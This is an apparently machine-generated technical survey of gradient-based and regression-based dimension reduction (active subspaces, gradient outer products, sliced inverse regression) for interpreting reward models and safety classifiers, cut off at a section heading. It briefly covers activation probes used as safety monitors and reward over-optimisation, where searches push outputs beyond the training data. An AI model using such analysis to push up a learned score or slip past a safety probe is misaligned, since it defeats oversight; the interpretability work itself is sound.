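# Dimension reduction for interpreting and optimising learned reward and safety models

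## Reward models, safety classifiers and what a direction in their input means

A reward model gives a language model's response a numerical score. Developers fit it to preference judgements, in which a person or another model compares two responses to the same prompt. They then use the score as a stand-in for human approval when they train a language model or filter its output. A safety classifier is similar in form, but developers fit it to labelled examples, and it scores how likely an input is to be harmful. Both kinds of model turn thousands of numbers into one score. Dimension reduction means finding a few combinations of these numbers that account for most of the change in the score. A person can plot the score against one or two combinations, and searching over two variables takes far less computation than searching over four thousand.

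### How developers fit the two models

Most reward models rest on comparisons because comparisons are cheap. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, note that annotators are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing a good one. To turn choices into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each item has a hidden strength p > 0 and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as p = eʳ turns this probability into σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function and r is the score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the training loss from there by maximum likelihood. For one pair, with score r⁺ for the preferred response and r⁻ for the rejected one, it is

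L = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻).

When the two responses have equal scores, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred response leads by two points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by two. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so, as *OR Else* (2026) points out, the data do not determine where zero lies on the scale. Adding any function of the prompt to the score also leaves every loss unchanged, because both responses in a pair share a prompt. Comparisons therefore determine how the score changes between responses to one prompt, but not how it changes between prompts.

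A safety classifier needs no pairs. Each example carries a label ℓ, equal to 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and the model computes a raw score s. The usual loss is the binary cross-entropy,

L = −[ℓ log σ(s) + (1 − ℓ) log(1 − σ(s))],

which is small when σ(s), the estimated probability of harm, is close to the label. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, used this loss to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their classifiers are probes, small predictors that run on the internal activations of the language model under watch, and a request whose probability exceeds a chosen threshold can trigger a countermeasure.

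From here on, f denotes the score function, which is the fitted model as a function from an input vector to one number. For a classifier, f can be either the raw score s or the probability σ(s). The derivative of σ(s) equals the derivative of s times σ(s)(1 − σ(s)), a factor of 0.25 at s = 0 and about 0.0025 at s = 6. A derivative-based analysis of the probability therefore gives very little weight to inputs on which the classifier is confident, a problem that using the raw score avoids.

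### Which numbers count as the input

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a finite vocabulary. A derivative measures the effect of an arbitrarily small change, but a change from one token to another can't be arbitrarily small. Differentiating with respect to text therefore requires choosing a continuous representation of it.

The earliest continuous input inside the network is the sequence of token embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before it does anything else. At the sizes used in *OR Else*, 512 tokens and 2,048 coordinates per token, this input has just over a million coordinates. Almost no point in that space corresponds to a text, because a small step away from one token's vector normally gives a vector that belongs to no token.

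Further along, the network computes hidden states, which are vectors of internal activations, at each layer. Keeping only one vector per text makes this input smaller. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes a classifier that takes the final hidden state at the last token of a prompt, which is 4,096 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety From Within*, instead average over all tokens at each layer. Reward models normally use the last token, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the standard recipe as discarding the outputs at every other position. Like embeddings, hidden states have the defect that an arbitrary vector of 4,096 numbers may not be one that any text produces.

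Hand-made features, such as the length of a response or a rating of its politeness, are few and readable, but the reward model does not take them as input. Somebody has to fit a second function from the features to the score, so any derivative is of that function and inherits its errors. This difficulty largely disappears outside language. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, fit reward models to simulated control tasks, where the input can be a vector describing the state of the system.

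### Gradients, directions and ridge functions

For a continuous input, the input gradient is the vector of rates at which the score changes with each coordinate while the weights stay fixed. For example, the function f(u, v) = (3u + 4v)² has gradient 2(3u + 4v) · (3, 4), which is (18, 24) at the point (1, 0), (24, 32) at (0, 1) and (−6, −8) at (1, −1). The gradient's length and sign change from point to point, but it is always a multiple of (3, 4).

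A direction is a vector of length one, here (0.6, 0.8). The slope of f along a direction is the dot product of that direction with the gradient. Along (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to (0.6, 0.8), the slope is zero everywhere, so a step of any size leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore depends on both u and v, but only through the combination t = 0.6u + 0.8v, with f = 25t².

A ridge function depends on its input only through a few linear combinations of the coordinates. It has the form f(x) = g(a₁·x, …, aₖ·x), with k smaller than the number of coordinates. The sums of multiples of a₁, …, aₖ form a subspace, which is a line for k = 1 and a plane for k = 2 if the two vectors are not parallel. Many functions do not have this structure. For example, the product uv has gradient (v, u), whose direction changes from point to point, so uv cannot be written as a function of one linear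 combination of u and v. It needs two, which is no reduction because there are only two variables.

### One direction at the last layer

Most reward models are ridge functions with k = 1 by construction, if one measures the input at the right place. Developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the part that predicts the next token and attach a linear layer with a single output. The score is then

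r = w·h + b,

where h is the final hidden state, w a vector of weights and b a constant. The practice is still current: *CRISP* (2026) describes two reward models of exactly this form, on language models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The gradient of r with respect to h is w for every response to every prompt. Out of 2,048 or 4,096 directions, one carries the whole score and the rest carry none of it.

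This result is close to trivial, because a network could compute any function of the text in its earlier, nonlinear layers, put the answer in one coordinate of its final hidden state, and leave the linear layer to read it off. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to an earlier layer is Jᵀw, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the final hidden state with respect to that layer. J varies with the text, so the gradient's direction does too.

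An experiment on two openly available reward models suggests that w may reveal little about the earlier computation. Each layer of these networks adds its output to a running total that becomes h, so the score splits exactly into one contribution per component, plus those of the token embedding and the constant. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) computed the contributions of 64 components along w, then swapped each component's activations between a preferred and a rejected response and measured how far the score moved. The average rank correlation between the contributions and the effects of swapping was −0.26 on the Skywork model and −0.03 on ArmoRM. For one Skywork pair, the largest contribution came from the last layer (5.6 points), while the largest effect came from a swap in the first (30.3 points). These figures come from three pairs per model in a single-author preprint, so the size of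 the correlations is unreliable. A plausible mechanism for the mismatch is that other routes through the network can make up for a change in a late component, while nothing downstream repairs a change in an early one.

Some reward models' scores are not linear even in the last layer's hidden state. Llama-type networks rescale this vector just before the linear layer, so the score is linear only in the rescaled vector; before rescaling, it also depends on the vector's length. *OR Else* replaces the linear layer with a small neural network that has 512 intermediate units, so its score can depend on up to 512 combinations of the 2,048 coordinates. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) also uses a two-layer head. ArmoRM scores a response on 19 objectives and weights them according to the prompt, so, as Nadaf observes, it has no single reward direction.

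A claim that a score is low-dimensional must therefore specify a layer. In *Active Subspace of Neural Networks*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2019) cut image classifiers at a chosen layer, treated everything after the cut as the function of interest, and counted the directions that mattered to the classifier's loss. Layers with thousands of units often had only dozens of such directions. A developer of a safety classifier can fit a linear probe at any layer, and each probe gives its own single direction. Jiao and colleagues fitted probes at every layer of several language models and weighted the layers by how well each probe performed. Kramár and colleagues used a layer from the middle of the model.

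### Inputs that vary, scores that change, weights that move

Three different objects go by the name of a low-dimensional subspace, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a reward model scores a response on its relevance x₁, its length x₂ and its tone x₃, from cold (negative) to warm (positive). All three features are independent and standardised, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score is

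f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃².

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the inputs vary most, without using f. In the example every direction has variance 1, so PCA cannot rank them. The score's gradient is (2, 1, x₃), so its slope differs between directions. The slope along (2, 1, 0)/√5, a blend of relevance and length, is √5 (about 2.24) at every point. The slope along (1, −2, 0)/√5 is zero everywhere, because one extra unit of relevance exactly offsets two fewer units of length. The slope along tone is x₃, which is zero for a response of average tone, positive for a warm one and negative for a cold one. f therefore depends on only two combinations of the three features, and the standard tool for finding them is the gradient matrix, an average built from the gradients at many inputs.

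Standardising matters because units affect both analyses. If length is recorded in words, with a standard deviation of 100, PCA will put length first regardless of the score, and the slope along length will shrink to 0.01 per word.

Cui and colleagues point out that a step along the first principal component follows variation in the data but doesn't guarantee any particular change in the function. The two analyses can still overlap. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applies PCA to the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses, so the preference labels determine the sign of each difference. Used as a reward model, the first component was slightly more accurate on a standard benchmark than a reward head trained on the same data (73.5 against 73.3 per cent with the smaller of two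 base models). The paper's mathematical argument linking PCA to reward learning is weaker. It centres the differences on zero and expands the Bradley–Terry gradient for small scores, which leads to the condition cΣw = 2λw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences and λ > 0 sets the penalty on large weights w. But the constant c is −1/4, and since Σ has no negative eigenvalues, the only solution is w = 0. Luo and colleagues call the relationship approximate, and the support for it comes from the experiments.

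A subspace of a reward model's weights is different from a subspace of its input. Zhou and Biyik restrict a reward model's weights θ to the form θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is a starting point, A is a fixed matrix and z is a short vector, because tracking uncertainty is feasible over z but not over all the weights. Each point in their subspace is a different reward model, whereas each point in an input subspace is a different response, or a different hidden state, under the same reward model. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) connects the two kinds of subspace by using the direction of a linear safety probe, which lies in hidden-state space, to select the neurons whose weights form a "safety parameter subspace".

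### Reading a score and raising it

One use of influential directions is interpretation, where an analyst wants to know what the model responds to on inputs like those it will receive. A direction answers this only partly, because the analyst still has to decide what the computed vector represents. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), linear probes separated harmful from benign prompts, but the two classes came from different datasets. The probes may have picked up source, topic or phrasing, so labelling the direction "harm" is a guess.

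In optimisation, someone searches for inputs with high scores. Sun and van der Schaar describe the common forms, which include training a language model against the reward model and discarding low-scoring responses at the time of use. Because the search picks inputs for being extreme, they no longer come from the distribution that supplied the training comparisons. In the invented reward model, suppose a search can move up to a distance R from the average response. As long as R is below 2.24, the best move changes only relevance and length. Beyond that point, every further gain comes from the quadratic term in tone, 0.5x₃². At R = 5 the highest-scoring responses have a tone about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If tone follows a normal distribution, fewer than one response in 100,000 is that extreme, and a training set of ordinary size would contain no comparisons to test whether the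 quadratic curve still holds there. Relying on the curve in that range risks over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

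## Finding influential directions from a model's gradients

When a score's gradient always points along the same line, a single gradient gives the only direction that affects the score. In most fitted models, the gradient changes direction between inputs, so an analyst has to combine many gradients. A plain average summarises them poorly because slopes of opposite sign cancel. For example, suppose a reward model is f = 2x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃², where x₃ measures tone. Its gradient is (2, 1, x₃). If x₃ averages zero, the mean gradient is (2, 1, 0), which omits tone even though a small change in tone would change the score of almost every response.

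The gradient matrix avoids this by averaging products of slopes:

C = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

Here ∇f(x) is the input gradient, written as a column, and E is an average over the reference distribution, the distribution of inputs the analyst wants to learn about. The entry of C in row i and column j is the average product of the slopes along coordinates i and j, so the diagonal holds the mean squared slopes. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) developed the theory for engineering simulations that take a lot of computation, and took the name "active subspace" from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis. Machine-learning papers usually call C the average gradient outer product, or AGOP.

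### Why eigenvectors give the directions

An eigenvector of C is a vector w, here of length one, for which Cw = λw, and the number λ is its eigenvalue. Each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope of the score along its eigenvector, and the proof takes one line. The slope along a direction v is v·∇f, so its mean square is

E[(v·∇f)²] = E[vᵀ∇f ∇fᵀv] = vᵀCv,

and for v = w this is wᵀ(λw) = λ.

C is symmetric, so it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors w₁, …, wₘ, numbered so that λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λₘ ≥ 0. Any direction v is a combination c₁w₁ + … + cₘwₘ whose squared coefficients add up to 1. Its mean squared slope is c₁²λ₁ + … + cₘ²λₘ, which is a weighted average of the eigenvalues and so cannot exceed λ₁. Therefore w₁ has the largest possible mean squared slope, and w₂ has the largest possible among directions perpendicular to w₁. The active subspace is the span of the first n eigenvectors,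 and the remaining eigenvectors are the inactive directions.

If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the average squared slope of f in the corresponding direction is zero, so the slope itself must be zero. Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016) prove in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation* that f is then constant along that direction wherever the reference distribution has support. The result does not cover inputs outside that region.

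In some functions, no direction is more influential than any other. For example, the product uv has gradient (v, u), so if u and v are independent standard normal variables, C is the identity matrix and every direction has a mean squared slope of 1.

### The computation, step by step

1. Choose a reference distribution and standardise the inputs. For a reward model, a natural choice is the set of responses that it will score in use. Ji, Ren and Law (2019), in *Uncertainty Propagation in Deep Neural Network Using Active Subspace*, instead added random noise to one image of a handwritten digit at a time, so each C described a digit classifier near a single image.
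2. Draw N inputs independently. If the input is a hidden state, this means drawing N texts and running the network on each up to the chosen layer.
3. Compute the gradient of f at each input by backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output backwards. Training uses the same procedure to differentiate with respect to the weights; here the weights stay fixed and the input varies. One forward and one backward pass give all m slopes, whereas changing one coordinate at a time would take m + 1 evaluations of the model.
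4. Average the outer products: Ĉ = (g₁g₁ᵀ + … + g_N g_Nᵀ)/N, where gⱼ is the gradient at the j-th input.
5. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Ĉ and sort them from largest to smallest.
6. Choose how many eigenvectors to keep. The products of an input with the retained eigenvectors are its new coordinates.

Many networks contain rectified linear units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. Their output has a kink at zero, so it has no gradient there. Ji and colleagues replaced these units with a smooth approximation, while Cui and colleagues kept them and used a subgradient, which at the kink can be any slope from 0 to 1.

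### The running example

Let relevance, length and tone be independent standard normal variables. The average of x₃ is 0 and the average of x₃² is 1, so the gradient (2, 1, x₃) gives

C = rows (4, 2, 0), (2, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1).

The blend of relevance and length, (2, 1, 0)/√5, has eigenvalue 5. Tone has eigenvalue 1, and the trade-off that leaves the score unchanged, (1, −2, 0)/√5, has eigenvalue 0. If w is an eigenvector, −w is too, with the same eigenvalue, so C doesn't show which way along a direction the score rises. The analyst has to check the slopes or plot the score to find out.

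A small sample shows how estimation goes wrong. Suppose an analyst draws only three responses, with tones of 0.5, −1 and 2. Their mean is 0.5 and their mean square 1.75, so

Ĉ = rows (4, 2, 1), (2, 1, 0.5), (1, 0.5, 1.75).

The eigenvalues are now about 5.35, 1.40 and 0, and the top direction is (0.85, 0.43, 0.30), which tilts 17 degrees towards tone. But the direction with eigenvalue zero is exactly right because every gradient is perpendicular to it.

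### How many gradients are enough

A common rule of thumb comes from Constantine and Gleich (2014), in *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo*. An analyst who wants to examine the k largest eigenvalues of a function with m inputs should draw

N = αk ln m

gradients, with α between 2 and 10. For ten eigenvalues and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, this gives between 166 and 832 gradients. For the million or so coordinates of a sequence of token embeddings, it gives between 277 and 1,386. Ji and colleagues set α and the eigenvalue count both to 10 for images of 784 pixels, which came to 667 gradients per image, a number that they describe as very conservative.

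The logarithm comes from a theorem, but the rest of the rule does not. The theorem assumes that no gradient is longer than some bound L. With the failure probability set to at most 2/m, it guarantees an estimate of λₖ within a relative error ε once

N ≥ 8 (L²/λ₁)(λ₁/λₖ)² ln m / ε².

In the running example no such L exists, because a normally distributed tone can be arbitrarily large. Where L does exist, the guarantee can be very loose. L² takes its smallest possible value, λ₁, only if all the gradients have the same length and lie along one line. One gradient is then enough to find the largest eigenvalue, but the formula gives about 6,700 for 10 per cent accuracy at m = 4,096.

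The ratio L²/λ₁ also depends implicitly on dimension. L² is at least the mean squared length of the gradient, which equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The ratio can be small if a few eigenvalues dominate, but if all m are equal it is at least m, and the required number of gradients grows like m ln m. This reconciles the rule with the more demanding condition in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026), a theoretical paper. For normally distributed inputs, the paper describes the sample average as close to the true one when N is much larger than m. A few hundred gradients are enough only if the score has few influential directions, which the analyst doesn't know in advance. The rule's practical record comes mostly from engineering models, and the applications that Constantine lists in later work had between 5 and 100 inputs.

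Finding the subspace can be easier than measuring its eigenvalues. If f depends on exactly d combinations of the inputs, every gradient lies in the same d-dimensional subspace, so the analyst needs only enough gradients to span it. In the running example, two responses with different tones are enough. *Learning the subspace of variation for global optimization of functions* (2024) treats this case and derives a sample size that keeps the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Ĉ above a chosen fraction of its true value. If the fraction is zero, the sample only has to be large enough to miss no direction.

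Since the constants in these theorems are usually unknown, Constantine and Gleich recommend a bootstrap. The analyst draws N gradients with replacement from the N already computed, recalculates the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and repeats this between 100 and 10,000 times. The spread of the results indicates how much they depend on the sample. To compare two estimates of a subspace, the analyst computes a distance between 0 and 1, which for a single direction is the sine of the angle between the estimates. A distance near 1 means that the sample does not determine the subspace reliably.

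The bootstrap resamples only the prompts already in the sample, so it can't detect a direction that appears only in prompts the sample missed. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 triggers a behaviour in a safety classifier that makes the gradient 100 times as long as usual and points it in a direction not seen with other prompts. The gradient's squared length is then 10,000 times the usual value, so this rare group contributes ten times as much to C as all other prompts together. A sample of 500 prompts has a 61 per cent chance of containing none of them, in which case every bootstrap replicate would give the same wrong top direction.

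The sample should also consist of texts the model was not trained on. Reusing the training inputs makes the fitted model and the average statistically dependent, and *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* notes that its result does not cover that case. Several gradients from the same text are not independent draws either.

### Why gaps between eigenvalues matter

If two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of their eigenvectors within the plane they span is equally valid. If they are nearly equal, a small error in Ĉ can swing the estimated eigenvectors a long way round. Constantine and Gleich make this precise. When the error in Ĉ is at most ελ₁ and ε is small enough, the distance between the true and estimated n-dimensional subspaces is at most

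4λ₁ε / (λₙ − λₙ₊₁).

In the running example, an error of 10 per cent (ε = 0.1) limits the distance for the top direction to 0.5, because the gap between the first two eigenvalues, 5 and 1, is wide. If the second eigenvalue were 4.9, the same error would leave the top direction undetermined, but the plane spanned by the first two directions would still be easy to find. Constantine and Gleich therefore advise plotting the eigenvalues with their bootstrap intervals and cutting where consecutive intervals are clearly separated. They suggest looking for another kind of structure if an analyst can use at most five directions and finds no gap among the first six eigenvalues.

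Users of PCA more often keep enough directions to reach a fixed share of the eigenvalue sum, such as 95 per cent. In the running example, the widest gap comes after the first eigenvalue, so the gap rule keeps one direction, which holds 5/6 of the sum, or 83 per cent, while the 95 per cent rule keeps two. A wide gap means that the estimated subspace is stable, but it does not measure how much of the score the subspace captures. Here the gap rule discards tone, which supplies every further gain once a search moves more than 2.24 from the average response.

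### Inputs with a million coordinates

For a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, C has 17 million entries and fits easily in memory. For 512 token embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, it has 1.1 trillion entries and would take up about 4.4 terabytes at four bytes per entry, but analysts don't need to build it. If G is the matrix whose columns are the N gradients, each divided by √N, then Ĉ = GGᵀ. The singular value decomposition, which factors a rectangular matrix into perpendicular directions and non-negative scales, gives the eigenvectors of Ĉ from G. The eigenvalues are the squares of the scales. For the token embeddings, G takes up about 2 gigabytes with 500 gradients.

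Ĉ has at most N nonzero eigenvalues, where N is the number of gradients. With 500 gradients in a million dimensions, more than 99.9 per cent of the eigenvalues are zero for any model, so these zeros are not evidence that the score is constant in the corresponding directions.

If G is too large to store, an analyst can keep a running summary of it. Cui and colleagues stored only r columns at a time. After each decomposition, they subtracted the smallest squared scale from all the squared scales, which emptied the last column, and put the next gradient there. Storage then grows with r rather than with the number of gradients, but the repeated subtraction makes the estimated eigenvalues too small.

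One can also work with products of C and a vector z without forming the matrix, because Ĉz is the average of gⱼ(gⱼ·z). Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* on small language models with up to 50 million parameters. They represented each of 256 input positions by 256 continuous coordinates, one per possible byte, so a full C would have been 65,536 by 65,536. From 96 texts and 96 random vectors, they estimated the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which measures the overall strength and concentration of the network's response. Standard iterative algorithms can use the same kind of product to find the leading eigenvectors, which this estimate did not require. Their result depends on how they extended discrete bytes to continuous coordinates, as it would for any model of text.

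The option that uses the least memory is to keep only the diagonal of C. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, *AGOP as Explanation* (2026) gives the diagonal's size as about 600 kilobytes, whereas the full matrix would take roughly 91 gigabytes. The diagonal ranks single coordinates but holds no information about combinations of them. In the running example it is (4, 1, 1), which does not show the trade-off between relevance and length.

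### From directions back to single features

An analyst who has found a direction may still want to know which features matter most. In *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces*, Constantine and Diaz (2015) propose an activity score for each feature. With n directions kept, the score of feature i is

αᵢ = λ₁w²ᵢ₁ + … + λₙw²ᵢₙ,

where wᵢⱼ is the i-th component of the j-th eigenvector. In the running example, keeping one direction gives 5 × (4/5, 1/5, 0) = (4, 1, 0) for relevance, length and tone. Keeping two gives (4, 1, 1).

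If every direction is kept, the activity scores equal the diagonal of C, which holds the mean squared slopes that statisticians already used to measure sensitivity. Keeping fewer directions can lower the scores but not raise them. *AGOP as Explanation* observes that, for a single input, ranking coordinates by squared slope is the same as ranking them by the size of the slope, which is what a basic saliency map of an image does.

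Sobol' total indices instead measure the share of the score's variance that involves a feature, alone or in combination with others. In the running example, the variance of f is 4 + 1 + 0.5 = 5.5, so the indices are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. Length and tone have equal mean squared slopes, yet tone accounts for half as much variance. For independent standard normal inputs, a feature's total index is never larger than its mean squared slope divided by the variance of f, so a small mean squared slope guarantees a small index. Constantine and Diaz give a similar inequality for inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, but their printed constant of 1/(4π²) should be 4/π². The printed bound fails for f(x) = x₁, where it is about 0.08 but the index is 1.

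Activity scores depend on a clear gap between eigenvalues. For f = (x₁² + x₂²)/2 with evenly spread inputs, both eigenvalues are 1/3. Keeping one direction can give scores of 1/3 and 0, although the function treats the two inputs identically. Milder distortions occur in practice. Constantine and Diaz computed all these measures for a seven-input formula for a piston's cycle time, and they describe the rankings as consistent. All the measures rank the piston's surface area first and the initial gas volume second. But the activity scores with one direction kept rank the piston's weight above the spring coefficient (0.0018 against 0.0007), while the mean squared slopes (0.0032 against 0.0040) and the Sobol' indices (0.051 against 0.067) reverse that order.

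These rankings suit hand-made features such as length, but are less useful for hidden states, whose individual coordinates usually have no known meaning. Since the diagonal of C can be computed from the same gradients without finding eigenvectors, the main reason to compute activity scores is to see how a feature contributes to the directions kept.

### Which function to differentiate

A reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y). Comparisons between responses to the same prompt determine this score only up to an added function b(x) of the prompt, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a proposition. *A-IPO* (2025), whose rewards also depend on the user's inferred intent, removes this ambiguity by choosing a convenient baseline.

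Adding b(x) changes the gradient with respect to the prompt by ∇b(x), which can be anything. For example, we can add a standardised prompt feature q, such as question difficulty, to the running example and replace f with f + 10q. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt stay the same, but the gradient becomes (2, 1, x₃, 10). The largest eigenvalue is now 105, and the top direction is (2, 1, 0, 10)/√105, with 95 per cent of its squared weight on q. An analyst would conclude that the reward model responds mainly to difficulty, even though preference judgements provide no evidence for or against the added term.

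The gradient with respect to the response, with the prompt held fixed, does not have this problem. To study how the prompt affects the preference between two responses, one can differentiate r(x, yₐ) − r(x, y_b), in which b(x) cancels. If the score contains the terms qx₁ + 10q, its slope along q is x₁ + 10, but the slope of the difference is just the gap in relevance between the two responses. When yₐ and y_b are drawn independently from the responses to x, the gradient matrix of the difference is twice the within-prompt covariance of the gradients of r, averaged over prompts. In practice, an analyst can compute the gradients for several responses to each prompt and subtract their mean before forming outer products. Sun and colleagues remove a similar ambiguity from language models. Adding the same number to all of a model's raw next-token scores leaves its predicted probabilities unchanged,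 so they subtract the mean score before differentiating.

Subtracting one response's score from the other's helps only if both scores depend on the same coordinates, such as the embeddings of the prompt's tokens. It doesn't help with the last-token hidden state, because each response has its own, hₐ or h_b, and the gradient of w·hₐ − w·h_b with respect to hₐ is still w. If training leaves the earlier layers unchanged, the loss depends on w only through the products w·(hₐ − h_b), so the comparisons don't determine the part of w orthogonal to all those differences. An analyst can exclude that part by considering only directions in which responses to the same prompt differ.

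For a safety classifier, we can differentiate either the probability σ(s) or the raw score s (the logit). Using the probability shrinks the gradient on inputs the classifier is confident about, and C squares the effect, so an input at s = 0 gets about 10,000 times the weight of one at s = 6. This can change the top direction. Suppose half the prompts have s = 0 and a gradient of s of length 1 along a direction a, while the other half have s = 6 and a gradient of length 3 along a perpendicular direction b. Then b has nine times the eigenvalue of a for the raw score, but a has more than 1,000 times the eigenvalue of b for the probability. Ji and colleagues saw this saturation in their digit classifier. Noise hardly changed its output when the top class had a score near 100 per cent, so they concentrated on images with a top score below 0.9.

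The probability is better for finding what changes borderline decisions, and the raw score is better for finding what the classifier responds to in general. If the raw score is linear in the input, as in a linear probe, both give the same direction.

Some studies differentiate a loss instead of a score. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) computes one gradient matrix for each layer of a language model from the next-token loss, averaging over selected positions in a set of texts. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, the slope of the loss with respect to the score s is σ(s) − ℓ, where ℓ is the label. At s = 6, this slope is −0.002 if the prompt is harmful and 0.998 if it is harmless. Squaring the slopes gives the misclassified prompt about 160,000 times as much weight as the correctly classified one. The gradient matrix of a loss therefore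 mostly reflects the inputs that the model gets wrong, and its top direction may not be the direction that most changes the score.

### An early application to image classifiers

In 2019, Cui and colleagues used the loss in an early attempt to count the influential directions inside a deep network. They defined the number of "active neurons" at a layer as the smallest number of eigenvectors whose eigenvalues make up at least 1 − ε of the total, with ε = 0.05 by default. Each "active neuron" is a direction that can involve every neuron in the layer. For VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier, on the CIFAR-10 dataset of small photographs, they report 105, 84, 54 and 36 active neurons at layers 4 to 7. Layer 4 has 8,192 neurons and the others have 16,384 each.

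The counts appear to use a looser threshold than the one in the definition. At layer 7, 36 directions supposedly cover 95 per cent of the eigenvalue sum, but in another of the paper's results, 50 directions leave out 6 per cent. One version of the formula in the paper applies the threshold to the square root of the share. This corresponds to about 90 per cent of the sum and would explain the lower counts.

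They tested whether so few directions were enough by removing all the layers after a cut, projecting the remaining network's output onto 50 directions and fitting a quadratic polynomial from those to the class scores. With the cut at layer 7, accuracy fell by 0.63 percentage points. After they retrained the whole compressed network, it reached 93.38 per cent, against 93.28 for the original, and took up 9.8 megabytes instead of 76.5. A cut at layer 5 reduced the size to 5.3 megabytes and the accuracy to 91.46 per cent. The accuracy before retraining is better evidence about the directions, because retraining can compensate for a poor choice. They also found that moving inputs along the top direction can change a network's predictions across much of a dataset.

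The results for ResNet-110, a deeper classifier, were weaker. Its eigenvalues fell off more slowly, and compressing it to about half its size lowered its accuracy by more than three percentage points, even after retraining. Cui and colleagues suggest that this is because each block in the network adds its output to its input. The matrix of derivatives across a block is then the identity plus a correction, so it is less likely to remove directions. The language models behind most reward models add up their layers' outputs in the same way, so VGG-19's low counts may not reliably indicate what a gradient matrix would show at their earlier layers.

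## Finding influential directions without the model's own gradients

Backpropagation requires access to the model's weights. An outside auditor who can only submit responses to a reward model and read the scores can't use it, nor can a developer who has human labels but no model yet. Even with the weights, gradients are a poor guide to influential directions if the score has fine ripples. Suppose f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂), with standard normal inputs. The second term never adds more than 0.01 to the score, but its slope, 10 cos(1000x₂), has a mean square of about 50, against 1 for x₁. The top eigenvector of the gradient matrix C, the average outer product of the input gradients, therefore lies along x₂, which hardly affects the score.

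Methods that don't use the model's gradients need only pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) of an input vector and an outcome. If the outcomes are a reward model's scores, the resulting directions describe that reward model. If the outcomes are human labels, the directions describe how the labels depend on the inputs, which may differ from what a reward model trained on those labels has learned.

### What a sufficient summary keeps

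Sufficient dimension reduction finds a few linear combinations of the inputs x that keep all the information x contains about the outcome y. Let B be a matrix whose k columns are directions in input space. The summary Bᵀx is sufficient if y is independent of x given Bᵀx. Once these k numbers are known, the rest of x adds no information about y, including its average, its spread and its chance of being extreme. Under mild conditions, there is a unique smallest subspace whose directions give a sufficient summary, called the central subspace.

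A weaker requirement is to keep only the conditional mean, E[y | x] = E[y | Bᵀx]. The smallest subspace that does this is the central mean subspace. Suppose people rate responses, their average rating depends on relevance x₁, and they disagree more about some responses than others because of how much humour x₂ the response contains:

y = x₁ + x₂ε,

where ε is independent noise with mean zero. The central mean subspace contains only x₁, while the central subspace also contains x₂. A developer deciding which responses need a second rater would want both.

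The two subspaces coincide for a reward model's own scores, because a fixed model always gives the same input the same score, leaving no spread to explain. They also coincide for harmful/harmless labels, because the probability of one label determines the whole distribution.

### Sliced inverse regression

Ordinary regression predicts the outcome from the inputs, whereas sliced inverse regression (SIR) computes the average input at each level of the outcome.

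1. Standardise the inputs: z = Σ^(−1/2)(x − μ), where μ is their mean and Σ their covariance matrix.
2. Sort the examples by outcome and cut them into H slices of equal size.
3. Average z within each slice to get the slice means m₁, …, m_H.
4. Form M = (m₁m₁ᵀ + … + m_H m_Hᵀ)/H.
5. Keep the eigenvectors of M with the largest eigenvalues and multiply each by Σ^(−1/2) to return to the original coordinates.

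The method assumes the linearity condition, which requires E[z | Bᵀz] to be a linear function of Bᵀz. Normally distributed inputs satisfy it. If P is the projection onto the central subspace of the standardised inputs, the condition implies E[z | Bᵀz] = Pz. Because z is independent of y given Bᵀz, averaging over a slice gives m_h = Pm_h, so every slice mean lies in the central subspace.

When the condition fails, SIR can return directions that have no effect on the score. Suppose the score depends only on relevance, but very relevant and very irrelevant responses both tend to be long. Responses in the top and bottom slices will then be longer than average and those in the middle slices shorter, so SIR will pick out length as a second direction. A language model's hidden states are not guaranteed to satisfy the condition. They are also hard to standardise, because with 4,096 coordinates Σ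 has no inverse unless the sample contains more than 4,096 texts. A common workaround is to keep only the leading principal components, which can discard a direction that varies little but affects the score a lot.

### A symmetric effect, and how SAVE finds it

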